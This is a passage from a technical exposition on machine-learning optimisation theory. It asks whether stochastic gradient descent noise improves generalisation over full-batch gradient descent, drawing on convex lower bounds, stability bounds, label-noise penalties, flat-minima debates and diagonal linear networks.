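After five epochs, SGD has about a hundredth of GD's risk because it has travelled 50 times further along nearly the same path. GD takes about 133 epochs to reach the same risk. An experimenter who saw only these two runs might wrongly credit the noise with better generalisation, but the noise has raised SGD's risk to about 75 times that of gradient flow.

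With noisy labels and a fixed budget, GD can instead reach a lower test loss than SGD, because SGD may already have fitted the label noise while GD, which progresses more slowly, has not. The difference would again come from training time, not from gradient noise.

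## Worst-case convex problems, where one pass of SGD beats full-batch descent

On some convex problems, one pass of SGD reaches a much lower population risk than gradient descent in the same number of steps. This advantage comes from using fresh data at every step, so it does not show that SGD noise regularises. The advantage can disappear during a second pass, and gradient flow stopped at the right time matches the population risk of one-pass SGD up to a constant factor.

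### Stochastic convex optimisation

In stochastic convex optimisation, a learner has n independent examples z and a loss f(w; z) of the parameters w. The training loss L(w) and the population risk R(w) keep their earlier meanings, with f as the loss. The parameters must stay in a ball of radius 1, so SGD and GD move w back to the nearest point of the ball whenever a step takes it outside.

The loss must be convex and Lipschitz (here, moving w by some distance changes the loss by at most that distance). It need not be smooth and can have kinks where the gradient jumps, as |w| does at zero. A guarantee must hold for every such loss and every distribution of examples, even if there are far more parameters than examples. Least squares with bounded data is a special case, after rescaling.

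One pass of SGD with learning rate γ = 1/√n has an expected excess risk of at most order 1/√n, and no algorithm can improve on this order in the worst case. To reach an excess risk of ε, SGD therefore needs about 1/ε² steps.

Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, proved that GD can do much worse. For any learning rate γ and number of steps k, there is a problem on which GD has an excess risk of at least order

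γ√k + 1/(γk)

up to a constant ceiling. The 1/(γk) term is the usual cost of stopping before the training loss is low, and the γ√k term comes from overfitting. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, had already proved an upper bound with the same two terms plus γk/n. The table shows what these rates give for n = 10,000, ignoring constants.

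| Method | Learning rate | Steps | Matched time | Single-example gradients | Worst-case excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass SGD | 0.01 | 10⁴ | 100 | 10⁴ | 0.01 |
| GD, same rate and steps | 0.01 | 10⁴ | 100 | 10⁸ | 1 |
| GD, same steps, best rate | 0.001 | 10⁴ | 10 | 10⁸ | 0.1 |
| GD, n² steps | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 100 | 10¹² | 0.01 |
| Gradient flow | → 0 | n/a | 100 | n/a | 0.01 |

With the same learning rate and number of steps as SGD, GD can have a constant excess risk that more data does not reduce. Even with the best learning rate for k steps, its worst-case excess risk is of order k^(−1/4), so GD needs about 1/ε⁴ steps to reach an excess risk of ε.

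The last row follows from the upper bound. With t = γk, the overfitting term γ√k equals √(γt), which vanishes as γ shrinks with t fixed. The sum of the remaining terms, 1/t + t/n, is smallest at t = √n, where it has the same order as the risk of one-pass SGD. GD therefore does worse than SGD at matched time because its steps are too large, and removing the noise does not in itself cause the failure.

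### How GD comes to overfit

In the problem that Amir, Koren and Livni constructed, each example contains d fair coin flips zⱼ, one for each parameter. Leaving out some tiny offsets, the loss has three parts:

- √(Σⱼ zⱼ min(wⱼ, 0)²), which penalises negative values of the parameters with zⱼ = 1
- max(0, maxⱼ wⱼ), which penalises the largest parameter if it is positive
- a tiny linear term, which pushes wⱼ up slightly if zⱼ = 0 and down more strongly if zⱼ = 1

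If zⱼ = 0 in every training example, making wⱼ negative is not penalised in training, but it is penalised on half of all new examples. Each parameter has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of being unpenalised in training, so the construction needs more than 2ⁿ parameters to have enough unpenalised ones. In 2024, Livni proved the same lower bound with a number of parameters proportional to n.

The first step of GD averages the tiny linear term over the whole training set. A single example with zⱼ = 1 outweighs all the others, so this step raises only the unpenalised parameters. On each later step, the second part of the loss lowers a different one of them, the largest, by γ to just below zero. After k steps, about k of these parameters equal −γ. This barely changes the training loss but raises the population risk by about ½γ√k.

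One-pass SGD avoids this failure because its early steps cannot depend on examples it has not yet used, so it cannot identify the parameters that the whole training set leaves unpenalised.

### Regularisers, momentum and added noise

Adding a ridge penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² does not remove the gap. The exact minimiser of the penalised training loss does have an excess risk of order 1/√n if λ is about 1/√n, but GD takes too long to get close to it. With the standard learning rate 2/(λ(k + 1)) at step k, the parameters are a weighted average of the past gradients, multiplied by −1/λ. If k gradients point along k different unpenalised parameters, the result has a norm of about 1/(λ√k). The penalty itself adds an error of order λ, so the total is of order

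1/(λ√k) + λ

Making both terms as small as ε again takes about 1/ε⁴ steps.

*Never Go Full Batch (in Stochastic Convex Optimization)* (Amir, Carmon and colleagues, 2021) extended the lower bound to every algorithm that uses the data only through the value and gradient of the full training loss. This covers momentum, adaptive learning rates, and GD with any regulariser or added noise that does not depend on the data. All of these need about n² steps, or n³ single-example gradients, to match SGD after n single-example gradients.

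Their problem adds a parameter w*, and moving it to −1 lowers the loss on every example by ε. Each full gradient has a component of size ε along w*, but also a component of size 1 along a new unpenalised parameter. Suppose an algorithm subtracts a times the sum of k such gradients. Moving w* lowers the loss by ε²ka, but moving the k other parameters raises the loss on new data by about ½a√k. The decrease exceeds the increase only if k > 1/(4ε⁴). An algorithm that guessed the right direction would escape this argument, so the proof hides the direction by rotating the problem at random in a much larger space.

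This result excludes only noise that does not depend on the data, whereas SGD noise comes from the gradients of individual examples. It therefore leaves open whether SGD noise helps when SGD reuses its training data.

### Why one pass works

The standard proof for one-pass SGD shows what it relies on. Let w° be the parameters with the lowest population risk and gₖ the gradient on the example that SGD draws at step k, whose length is at most 1. Then

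‖wₖ₊₁ − w°‖² ≤ ‖wₖ − w°‖² − 2γ gₖ·(wₖ − w°) + γ²

Because the example is fresh, the average of gₖ is the population gradient ∇R(wₖ). By convexity, the average of gₖ·(wₖ − w°) is then at least the excess risk at wₖ. Adding the inequality up over k steps from w₀ = 0 gives

average excess risk over the k steps ≤ 1/(2γk) + γ/2

With γ = 0.01 and k = 10,000, the bound is 0.01. The averaged parameters do at least as well, also by convexity.

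The noise does not help in this proof. It can only add to the γ² term, which weakens the bound, and the same bound holds for noiseless descent on the population risk. The proof relies on gₖ being an unbiased estimate of the population gradient. This fails when SGD reuses an example, because wₖ already depends on it. If SGD samples with replacement from the training set, gₖ is instead an unbiased estimate of ∇L(wₖ), and the same steps bound the training loss.

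One-pass SGD can generalise well without minimising the training loss. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) constructs a problem on which one-pass SGD with step size γ = 1/√n ends with a training loss that exceeds the minimum by a constant, but a population risk within order 1/√n of the lowest possible value. Implicit regularisation is usually supposed to work by choosing a good solution among those that fit the training data, which is not how one-pass SGD succeeds here.

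### Overfitting on the second pass

The main result of Vansover-Hager and colleagues concerns what happens when SGD continues past the first epoch. From the end of the second pass onwards, for up to n passes, the worst-case excess risk is of order

1/(γk) + γ√k

where k counts all the steps taken so far. At γ = 1/√n, the optimal choice for one pass, the second term is at least 1 from the second pass onwards. A single extra pass can therefore raise the excess risk from order 1/√n to a constant. A smaller learning rate helps, but with n = 10,000 and two passes, the best constant rate still gives an error of about 0.1. Returning to an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 passes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

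This holds whether SGD reshuffles the data before each pass, shuffles once or uses any other order. If SGD samples with replacement, the same rate applies after about n log n steps, by which time it has probably drawn every example at least once.

The construction uses about 500 parameters per training example. During the first pass, tiny changes in the parameters record the examples that SGD has used. After that, the gradient moves SGD towards a point that fits all n training examples but does badly on about half of new ones. GD can record all the examples in its first step, because that step uses the whole training set.

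After a second pass, SGD's worst-case rate becomes the same as that of GD with the same learning rate and number of steps. The batches in the second pass are just as random as in the first, so this is evidence against noise being the source of the one-pass advantage. SGD still computes n times fewer gradients. The equal rates do not show that SGD and GD perform alike on any particular problem, because the hardest problem for one may be easy for the other.

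Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, constructed a problem with 6n parameters whose unique training-loss minimiser has constant excess risk. Every point whose training loss is within order n^(−1.5) of the minimum also overfits, so SGD noise cannot help if SGD trains to that accuracy.

They also proved that once t = γk exceeds √n, the worst-case excess risk of GD is at least of order √(t/n^1.5), up to a constant ceiling. The bound depends only on t, so smaller steps do not avoid it. With n = 10,000, the bound is about 0.01 at t = 100 and reaches the ceiling at around t = 1,000,000. Gradient flow's good performance in the table therefore depends on early stopping.

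### Why this is consistent with least squares

The least-squares theorems compare SGD with a noiseless path on the same training loss, so they do not cover one-pass SGD, which descends the population risk.

The mean-path argument also requires the gradient to be linear in w, which is not true of a loss with kinks, so it cannot rule out a benefit from noise on the problems in this section. However, the gap between one-pass SGD and full-batch descent is not evidence of such a benefit, because gradient flow does as well as one-pass SGD up to a constant.

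Amir, Koren and Livni point out that regression and general linear models do not show this gap between algorithms. With enough examples to learn at all, any solution with a nearly minimal training loss also has a nearly minimal population risk. Their separation needs losses for which some solutions with nearly minimal training loss have a much higher population risk than others.

In some problems, one-pass SGD does worse than methods that reuse the data. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) studies single-index models, whose output depends on the input through a single projection. GD can learn these models from a number of examples proportional to the input dimension d, whereas one-pass SGD needs more by a factor that grows with log d. For linear regression in a fixed dimension, Yan and colleagues show that, under any learning-rate schedule, the risk of one-pass SGD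 has a lower bound that grows with the condition number of the features. Making many passes removes this dependence.

### Stability bounds for smooth losses

Algorithmic stability is a common tool for bounding how much SGD overfits when it reuses data. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) call an algorithm ε-uniformly stable if replacing any one training example changes its expected loss on any point by at most ε. The expected gap between its population risk and its training loss is then also at most ε.

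They proved a bound for convex losses that are smooth, meaning that the gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. If every learning rate is at most 2/β and the loss has slope at most 1, SGD is uniformly stable with

ε ≤ (2/n) Σₖ γₖ = 2t/n

To see why, suppose SGD runs with the same random choices on two training sets that differ in one example. With probability 1 − 1/n, a step uses an example that both sets share and cannot move the two runs further apart. With probability 1/n, it uses the example that differs, which adds at most 2γ to the distance. The average distance therefore grows by at most 2γ/n per step.

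The same argument works for GD. Each step uses the differing example but gives it a weight of 1/n, so the distance again grows by at most 2γ/n. *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima* (2017) proves stability for GD alongside the SGD theorem, and *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (2019) notes that the argument covers any batch size and any number of passes. At matched time, SGD and GD therefore have the same bound, as does gradient flow in the limit of small steps, so the bound gives no reason to expect noise to help.

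With n = 10,000 and γ = 0.01, each pass of SGD adds 0.02 to this bound, so on smooth losses SGD can make many passes before it overfits severely. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) shows that SGD with momentum keeps an excess risk of order 1/√n over arbitrarily many passes if the learning rate is inversely proportional to the number of steps.

The proof requires that an update on a shared example never moves the two runs further apart, but it can if the loss has a kink. For the loss |w| with γ = 0.1, one step moves runs at w = 0.01 and w = −0.01 to −0.09 and 0.09, so the distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.18. Bassily and colleagues proved that for non-smooth losses, the distance between the final parameters can grow to order γ√k + γk/n for GD, and for SGD once it has taken at least n steps. Before that, SGD's first term is multiplied by k/n,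 because SGD may not yet have drawn the example that differs between the two datasets.

Stability does not explain the success of one-pass SGD. With γ = 1/√n, this bound is already a constant at the end of the first pass, yet the population risk is close to optimal. Uniform stability also takes the worst case over examples, which, as *On-Average Stability of Multipass Preconditioned SGD and Effective Dimension* (2026) points out, removes any dependence on the data distribution. SGD and GD can therefore have the same stability bound but differ in risk on a particular data set, as in least squares.

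## How noise shifts the average path when the loss is not quadratic

In least squares with independently drawn batches, the average of SGD runs follows the path of gradient descent because the gradient is a linear function of the parameters. With most other losses the gradient is nonlinear, so the scatter of the runs shifts their average. The shift is often towards parameters where the loss is flatter, and several theorems describe it as descent on a loss with an extra penalty. Whether a lower penalty also means a lower population risk depends on the problem.

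### The average gradient over a cloud of parameters

Suppose that many SGD runs from the same start have reached parameters w = w̄ + z, where w̄ is their mean and the deviations z average to zero. With a single parameter, a Taylor expansion of the slope around w̄ gives

L′(w̄ + z) = L′(w̄) + L″(w̄) z + ½ L‴(w̄) z² + …

Averaging over the runs removes the second term, because positive and negative deviations cancel. The third term remains, because z² is never negative. With many parameters and V = Cov(w), the same steps give

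E[∇L(w)] ≈ ∇L(w̄) + ½ ∇ tr(∇²L(w̄) V)

where ∇²L is the Hessian and the last gradient treats V as a constant. The average run therefore moves as if it were also descending ½ tr(∇²L V), which is the curvature of the loss weighted by how widely the runs spread in each direction. A least-squares loss has the same Hessian everywhere, so this term has no slope and the drift disappears.

A loss with two parameters, u and q, gives a simple example:

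L(u, q) = ½ (1 + q²) u²

Suppose a model predicts √2·u for one example and √2·uq for another, and both targets are 0. Its training loss is ½(1 + q²)u². Every point with u = 0 fits both examples, so these points form the floor of a valley. The curvature across the valley is 1 + q², and the slope in q is qu². Gradient flow that starts on the floor at q = 1 stays there. If SGD runs scatter around the floor with a variance of 0.01 in u, the average slope in q is 0.01q, and the average run drifts towards q = 0, where the valley is widest.

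The drift continues only while noise keeps the iterates scattered. Ordinary mini-batch noise shrinks to zero as the residuals do, so SGD stops at whatever value of q it has reached.

### A modified loss for reshuffled SGD

The usual practice of reshuffling the data every epoch produces a drift of its own. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, divided the training set into m = n/B batches with losses L̂₁, …, L̂ₘ and averaged one epoch of SGD over all orders of the batches. They proved that for a small but finite learning rate, the average stays close to gradient flow on the modified loss

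L̃(w) = L(w) + (γ/4m) Σⱼ ‖∇L̂ⱼ(w)‖²

The extra term penalises the squared norms of the mini-batch gradients. Since these gradients average to the full gradient, the penalty splits into two parts:

L̃ = L + (γ/4) ‖∇L‖² + (γ/4m) Σⱼ ‖∇L̂ⱼ − ∇L‖²

Full-batch gradient descent has the first part too, (γ/4)‖∇L‖², because it comes from the finite size of the steps. Only the second part comes from batching. Averaged over random divisions of the data into batches, the second part equals

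((n − B)/(n − 1)) · (γ/4B) · tr C(w)

where C(w) is again the covariance of the single-example gradients. When the batches are small and the examples' gradients differ widely, this part dominates, and the penalty scales with γ/B.

At a minimum of the training loss, the full-batch part of the penalty has zero gradient, but the batching part can still push the parameters away. In the interpolation regime, however, every example's gradient is zero at a perfect fit, so the whole penalty is zero there. The modified loss then has the same global minima as L and does not favour one perfect fit over another. The penalty can affect which one SGD reaches only by changing the path it takes.

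### Outline of the proof and its range

A batch late in the epoch computes its gradient at parameters that the earlier batches have already moved. To second order in γ, the epoch therefore ends at

w₀ − mγ ∇L + γ² Σⱼ Σ_{k before j} ∇²L̂ⱼ ∇L̂ₖ

with all derivatives taken at w₀. Every order of the batches has a reversed order in which j and k change places. The average of the double sum is therefore half the sum over all pairs with j ≠ k:

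½ [ m² ∇²L ∇L − Σⱼ ∇²L̂ⱼ ∇L̂ⱼ ]

Gradient flow on L, run for the matched time mγ, produces the first piece. The second piece is the correction for SGD, which is a small gradient descent step on the penalty because ∇²L̂ⱼ ∇L̂ⱼ = ½ ∇‖∇L̂ⱼ‖².

The correction arises because a reshuffled epoch never uses the same batch twice, so the pairs with j = k are missing. With independent draws, the same batch can be drawn more than once, and the same calculation leaves only the full-batch part of the penalty. The average path then departs from gradient descent only because the parameters spread out across runs. This spread takes time to build up, but in the long run its variance, and so the drift it causes, also scales with γ/B.

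The proof drops terms of order (mγ)³, so mγ, the gradient-flow time that corresponds to one epoch, must be small. Smith, Dherin and colleagues call this "an extreme approximation". In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the best learning rate at a batch size of 32 was 1/64, which gives mγ of about 24. The result also describes only the average run and does not apply near the stability limit, where the expansion in powers of γ does not converge.

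Beneventano (2023), in *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement*, removed part of this restriction. His analysis still requires the parameters to move little during an epoch, but it allows the curvature multiplied by mγ to be large. He found that the batching penalty has its full weight in flat directions, while in strongly curved directions its weight falls roughly in inverse proportion to the curvature. On average, reshuffled SGD therefore behaves like SGD with replacement in strongly curved directions and reduces the gradient covariance along flat ones. It also crosses flat regions faster and with less scatter than SGD with replacement, although Beneventano notes that the two may end at the same minima.

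Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) found in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* that mini-batch noise reverses the effect of β₂, which controls how much weight Adam gives to past squared gradients. Raising β₂ weakens the bias towards flat regions when batches are large and strengthens it when they are small. They predicted that the switch occurs near a batch size of 2 tr C/‖∇L‖². Experiments on a small Transformer and a language model with 280 million parameters agreed with the predicted directions.

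### Least squares with reshuffling

The modified loss takes a simple form for least squares with batches of one. The gradient on example i is rᵢxᵢ, so

L̃(w) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (1 + (γ/2)‖xᵢ‖²) rᵢ²

Reshuffled SGD therefore behaves on average like descent on a least-squares loss that gives more weight to examples with large inputs. If the model can fit every example, this weighting does not change the final solution, because all the residuals can be zero at once. Lok and colleagues confirmed this without assuming a small learning rate. With more parameters than examples, reshuffled SGD generally converges on average to the same limit as gradient descent. With fewer parameters than examples and noisy labels, the limit depends on the learning rate.

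For example, suppose a one-parameter model has two training examples, x = 1 with target 0 and x = 2 with target 2. The first alone gives w = 0, the second alone gives w = 1, and ordinary least squares on both gives w = 0.8. With γ = 0.1, the modified loss weights the two examples by 1.05 and 1.2, which moves the solution to w = 0.821. The exact limit from Lok and colleagues' formula is 0.826.

The table gives the long-run excess risk for two possible values of the true parameter, assuming that new inputs have the same mean square as the training inputs (2.5). The values for reshuffled SGD are for the parameters at the end of each epoch.

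| True parameter | Gradient descent | SGD with replacement | Reshuffled SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.069 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0.113 | 0.132 | 0.134 |

If the true value is 1, reshuffled SGD has a lower expected risk than gradient descent, which is impossible for SGD with independent draws. This happens because the shift in the mean is towards the true value and lowers the risk by more than the small scatter around the mean raises it. If the true value is 0.5, the same shift makes the risk higher than that of either gradient descent or SGD with independent draws.

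In the standard linear model, the shift does not lower the expected risk over the label noise. By the Gauss–Markov theorem, ordinary least squares has the lowest variance of all linear unbiased estimates when the labels have independent noise of equal variance. The limit of the average reshuffled run is also linear in the labels and unbiased, so its expected risk cannot be lower. Reshuffling could lower the risk after long training if examples with large inputs had more accurate labels, because it gives those examples extra weight.

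### Label noise that continues after a perfect fit

Ordinary mini-batch noise disappears at a perfect fit, but noise added to the labels does not. In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021), Damian, Ma and Lee studied SGD that adds a fresh random error of +σ or −σ to every target in the batch at each step. Let fᵢ(w) be the model's prediction on example i. The noisy gradient is the ordinary mini-batch gradient minus the batch average of εᵢ∇fᵢ(w), where εᵢ is the label error. Even at a perfect fit, the label errors still move the parameters that affect the predictions.

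The label noise contributes gradient noise with covariance (σ²/B)G, where G is the average of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ over the training set. At a perfect fit, G is also the Hessian of the training loss. The noise is therefore strongest in the directions that pull the parameters back most strongly. The two effects balance, and for a small learning rate the cloud has the same variance, γσ²/(2B), in every direction with non-zero curvature. Putting this into the drift formula gives

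½ ∇ tr(∇²L V) ≈ (γσ²/B) · ∇ [¼ tr ∇²L]

SGD with label noise thus descends the training loss plus a penalty on the trace of the Hessian, with strength λ = γσ²/B. When label noise is the only source of gradient variation, this penalty is the same as the batching penalty for reshuffled SGD, (γ/4B) tr C, although the two drifts arise differently.

Damian and colleagues also derived the penalty for larger learning rates:

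R(w) = −(1/2γ) tr log(I − (γ/2) ∇²L(w))

A Hessian eigenvalue s contributes s/4 + γs²/16 + γ²s³/48 + … to R, so R weights large eigenvalues more heavily than the trace does. The contribution is about 39% above s/4 at γs = 1 and about three times s/4 at γs = 1.9. Ordinary momentum with coefficient β multiplies λ by 1/(1 − β), a factor of 10 at the common value β = 0.9.

They prove that SGD with label noise, started close to a perfect fit, comes near a stationary point of L + λR with high probability, in a number of steps polynomial in the required accuracy. They assume smooth predictions, a learning rate below the stability limit and a training loss that is not too flat near its minima. A stationary point is only where L + λR has zero slope, so the theorem does not guarantee that SGD finds the flattest perfect fit.

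In the valley example, label noise with σ = 0.5, γ = 0.1 and B = 1 keeps the variance of u at about 0.014, and the average q then falls from 1 to 0.5 in about 500 steps. The drift is slower with larger batches. It moves the parameters by γλ∇R per step, so it takes roughly 1/(γλ) steps to have a sizeable effect, which is about 100,000 steps for the same σ and γ with a batch size of 256.

Damian and colleagues tested the prediction on ResNet18, an image-recognition network, trained on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation or weight decay. Full-batch training reached 100% training accuracy and 76% test accuracy. They then continued training with SGD, flipping each label with probability 0.2, and test accuracy rose to that of ordinary SGD from a random start. When they started instead from a deliberately bad solution that fit the training data perfectly but had 48% test accuracy, the same procedure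 came within one percentage point of ordinary SGD. Test accuracy rose as the trace of the Hessian fell. These results are good evidence that label noise can move a network away from a perfect fit that generalises poorly, but weaker evidence that flatness caused the improvement, since many other properties of the network also changed and ordinary SGD did as well from a random start without added label noise.

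The argument extends to other kinds of noise near a single reference point, but the covariance of the cloud of iterates then depends on that point, so the local penalties need not combine into one fixed penalty throughout training. Damian and colleagues give an example in which mini-batch SGD cycles forever, which it could not do if it were descending a fixed function.

### Why a flatter minimum need not have a lower risk

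These theorems all prove that noise moves the average run towards a lower penalty. This bias lowers the population risk only if a lower penalty also means a lower loss on new examples. In the valley example, a model could predict q for a new input. Moving from q = 1 to q = 0 then lowers the loss on that input from 0.5 to 0 if its target is 0, but raises it from 0 to 0.5 if its target is 1. The training loss is the same in both cases.

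Roberts (2018), in *SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error*, gave one reason to expect a benefit from SGD noise. A full-batch step lowers the training loss more than it lowers the population risk, because it partly fits random features of the sample. Roberts found that this difference averages γ tr C/n per step over training sets. He also found that, compared with two full-batch steps, two SGD steps that each use half the data add a penalty of γ tr C/(4n), which agrees with the later formula at B = n/2. SGD is thus biased towards parameters where a full-batch step would overfit less. The calculation treats the current parameters as independent of the training set, which stops being true as training proceeds. Roberts acknowledges that the training and test gradients then diverge and that this is another source of overfitting.

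Damian and colleagues offer a second reason. Near a perfect fit, their penalty limits how sensitive the predictions are to the parameters, and an existing upper bound on test error depends on that sensitivity. They call their version of the bound informal because it drops higher-order terms. Reducing an upper bound also does not guarantee a lower error.

The best-known objection is that flatness depends on how a network's parameters are scaled. For example, a network with two weights a and c might predict acx from an input x and be trained on one example, with x = 1 and target 1. Every pair with ac = 1 gives the same prediction for every input, but the trace of the Hessian at such a pair is a² + c², which is 2 at a = c = 1 and about 100 at a = 10, c = 0.1. Label noise would move the second pair towards the first without changing any prediction. Dinh and colleagues made the general argument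 for ReLU networks in 2017. Researchers have since proposed measures of flatness that do not depend on scaling, but Cattaneo and Shigida describe the evidence for them as still mixed.

A stronger objection is that flat minima can generalise badly even when scaling is not the issue. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2025) studies smooth convex losses and counts a minimum as flat only if the training loss is zero throughout a ball around it. The paper constructs a problem in which, with constant probability over the sample, one flat minimum has a population risk that does not shrink with more data, while a sharp minimum generalises optimally. It also analyses gradient descent on the highest training loss within a fixed distance of the current parameters, a method designed to find flat minima. The method finds them, but its population risk may not shrink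 with more data when that distance is only slightly larger than the radius of the flat region. Ordinary GD and SGD reach an optimal risk of order 1/n in the same setting. These are worst-case constructions, so they do not show that flatness is usually harmful, but they rule out a general theorem that flatter minima have lower risk.

Schliserman and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Wen and colleagues, which found cases where flat minima of two-layer ReLU networks generalise poorly. The study measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which label noise reduces at small learning rates, so the objection applies directly to the penalty that Damian and colleagues derived.

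In larger experiments, reported in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams found that weight decay, data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method meant to find flat minima, often led to sharper minima, which could coincide with better generalisation and calibration. In their synthetic classification tasks, a tighter decision boundary increased sharpness even when the model generalised perfectly. A sharper minimum can therefore reflect a more complicated target function rather than a worse fit.

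Whether the penalty lowers risk depends on the model and the data. It does in linear regression with squared parameters, for instance, where label noise provably leads SGD to the true solution if that solution is sparse.

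## Diagonal and deep linear networks, where noise selects simpler solutions

In linear regression with squared parameters, mini-batch noise changes which perfect fit training reaches, even without added label noise. The noise has the same effect as starting gradient flow from smaller parameters, so training reaches sparser solutions, with fewer coefficients far from zero. In networks with full weight matrices, noise can similarly lower the rank of the weights. These solutions have a lower population risk only if the true model is also sparse or low-rank.

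### Linear regression with squared parameters

A diagonal linear network makes the same predictions as linear regression, x·β, but trains two parameters for each coefficient:

βⱼ = w₊,ⱼ² − w₋,ⱼ²

The minus sign allows negative coefficients. The model can be written equivalently as βⱼ = uⱼvⱼ, which is a two-layer network with diagonal weight matrices and no activation function.

The squared loss is convex in β but not in the parameters. With one feature, x = 1 and a target of 1, the settings (w₊, w₋) = (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both fit perfectly, but their midpoint (0, 0) predicts 0. The gradient is zero at (0, 0), which is not a minimum, so training that starts near this point is slow. With more features than examples, infinitely many vectors β usually fit the training data exactly.

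Halving the earlier training loss, to (1/4n) Σᵢ rᵢ², removes a factor of 2 from the gradients. A single-example SGD step is then

w₊,ⱼ ← (1 − aⱼ) w₊,ⱼ, w₋,ⱼ ← (1 + aⱼ) w₋,ⱼ, with aⱼ = γ rᵢ xᵢⱼ

Each step therefore changes a parameter in proportion to its current size.

### The starting scale decides which fit gradient flow reaches

Suppose that every parameter starts at α > 0, so that β starts at zero. In gradient flow the steps are infinitely small, and the repeated multiplications become exponentials:

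βⱼ = α²(e^(qⱼ) − e^(−qⱼ)) = 2α² sinh(qⱼ)

Here q is a combination of the training vectors xᵢ. If α is large, the qⱼ stay small and sinh(qⱼ) is close to qⱼ, so β is nearly a combination of the xᵢ. Gradient flow then approaches the perfect fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm (the length ‖β‖), as in least squares. If α is small, some qⱼ must become large before any coefficient can reach a useful size. Because sinh grows exponentially, the features with the largest qⱼ then get almost all the weight. The limit is the perfect fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm (the sum of the |βⱼ|). This fit is often sparse.

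For example, with one training point x = (2, 1) and target 2, the perfect fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (1, 0), and the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm is (0.8, 0.4).

| Starting scale α | β₁ at the end of gradient flow | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 |

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, proved that for every α, if gradient flow reaches a perfect fit, it is the one that minimises

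Σⱼ [ βⱼ arcsinh(βⱼ/(2α²)) − √(βⱼ² + 4α⁴) ]

This function, the hyperbolic entropy, behaves like the ℓ1 norm for small α and like the squared ℓ2 norm for large α. A moderately large α gives a solution with nearly the smallest ℓ2 norm, but the guarantee for the ℓ1 norm requires α to be exponentially small in the number of features. Training with such a small α is also slow because it starts very close to the saddle point at zero.

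### Noise lowers the effective scale

One SGD step multiplies the product w₊,ⱼ w₋,ⱼ by

(1 − aⱼ)(1 + aⱼ) = 1 − aⱼ²

Each small SGD step shrinks the product of the two parameters, because the first-order changes to the product cancel and the second-order change is always negative. In gradient flow, the second-order changes sum to zero, so the product stays at α² throughout training.

Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, turned this into a theorem about stochastic gradient flow. Their noise term for each parameter is proportional to the parameter itself and to the square root of the training loss, as in SGD. For a small enough constant learning rate, they proved that the flow converges with high probability to a perfect fit. This fit minimises the same hyperbolic entropy, but with α replaced for each coefficient by

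α∞,ⱼ = α exp( −γ Sⱼⱼ ∫₀^∞ L(s) ds )

where Sⱼⱼ is the mean square of feature j over the training set and L is the training loss in the earlier convention, (1/2n) Σᵢ rᵢ². The formula agrees with the discrete step. The average of aⱼ² is about 2γ²SⱼⱼL, and a unit of time contains 1/γ steps, so the logarithm of the product falls at a rate of about 2γSⱼⱼL.

The solution is therefore the one that gradient flow would reach if it started from α∞. The integral is larger when the training loss falls slowly, so slower training gives a sparser solution. For small α, the integral is of order ‖β‖₁ ln(‖β‖₁/α²), where ‖β‖₁ is the smallest ℓ1 norm of any perfect fit. Under a further assumption that the coefficients stay bounded during training, Pesme and colleagues derived

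α∞/α ≤ (α²/‖β‖₁)^ζ

for some ζ > 0, so the relative reduction is greater from a smaller start.

The result depends on the structure of the noise. SGD noise changes q only by adding linear combinations of the xᵢ, so the final q is still a linear combination of the xᵢ, as minimising the hyperbolic entropy requires. Noise of equal strength in every direction would break this condition, and Pesme and colleagues stress that not every form of noise improves the solution.

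The theorem gives the direction of the effect but guarantees very little about its size. The proof requires a learning rate below

γ = 1 / ( 400 ln(4/p) · λ_max · ‖β‖₁ ln(√2‖β‖₁/α²) )

for small α, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n and p ≤ ½ is the probability of failure. With gradient flow's value for the loss integral, α∞ is then less than 0.1% below α. Pesme and colleagues believe that the logarithm in the limit is an artefact of the proof, and their experiments used much larger learning rates.

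### Experiments on sparse regression

Pesme and colleagues used 40 training examples with 100 Gaussian features, only 5 of which affected the targets, and no label noise. SGD and GD used the same learning rate, the largest at which training still converged. SGD reached a lower validation loss than GD from a range of starting scales α, and the effects of the two methods on sparsity differed by more than a factor of ten. Two SGD runs from α = 0.1 differed only in their random draws, and the run with the larger loss integral ended with the lower validation loss.

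In a second experiment, Pesme and colleagues ran SGD from α = 0.01, computed α∞ from the losses along that run, and then started GD from α∞. GD converged to nearly the same solution as SGD in a similar number of steps. This is strong evidence that, in this model, the smaller effective scale accounts for the difference between the two methods. Separately, five runs of SGD and five simulations of stochastic gradient flow had similar training and validation losses, so the continuous approximation was adequate here.

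### Larger steps help SGD and can hurt gradient descent

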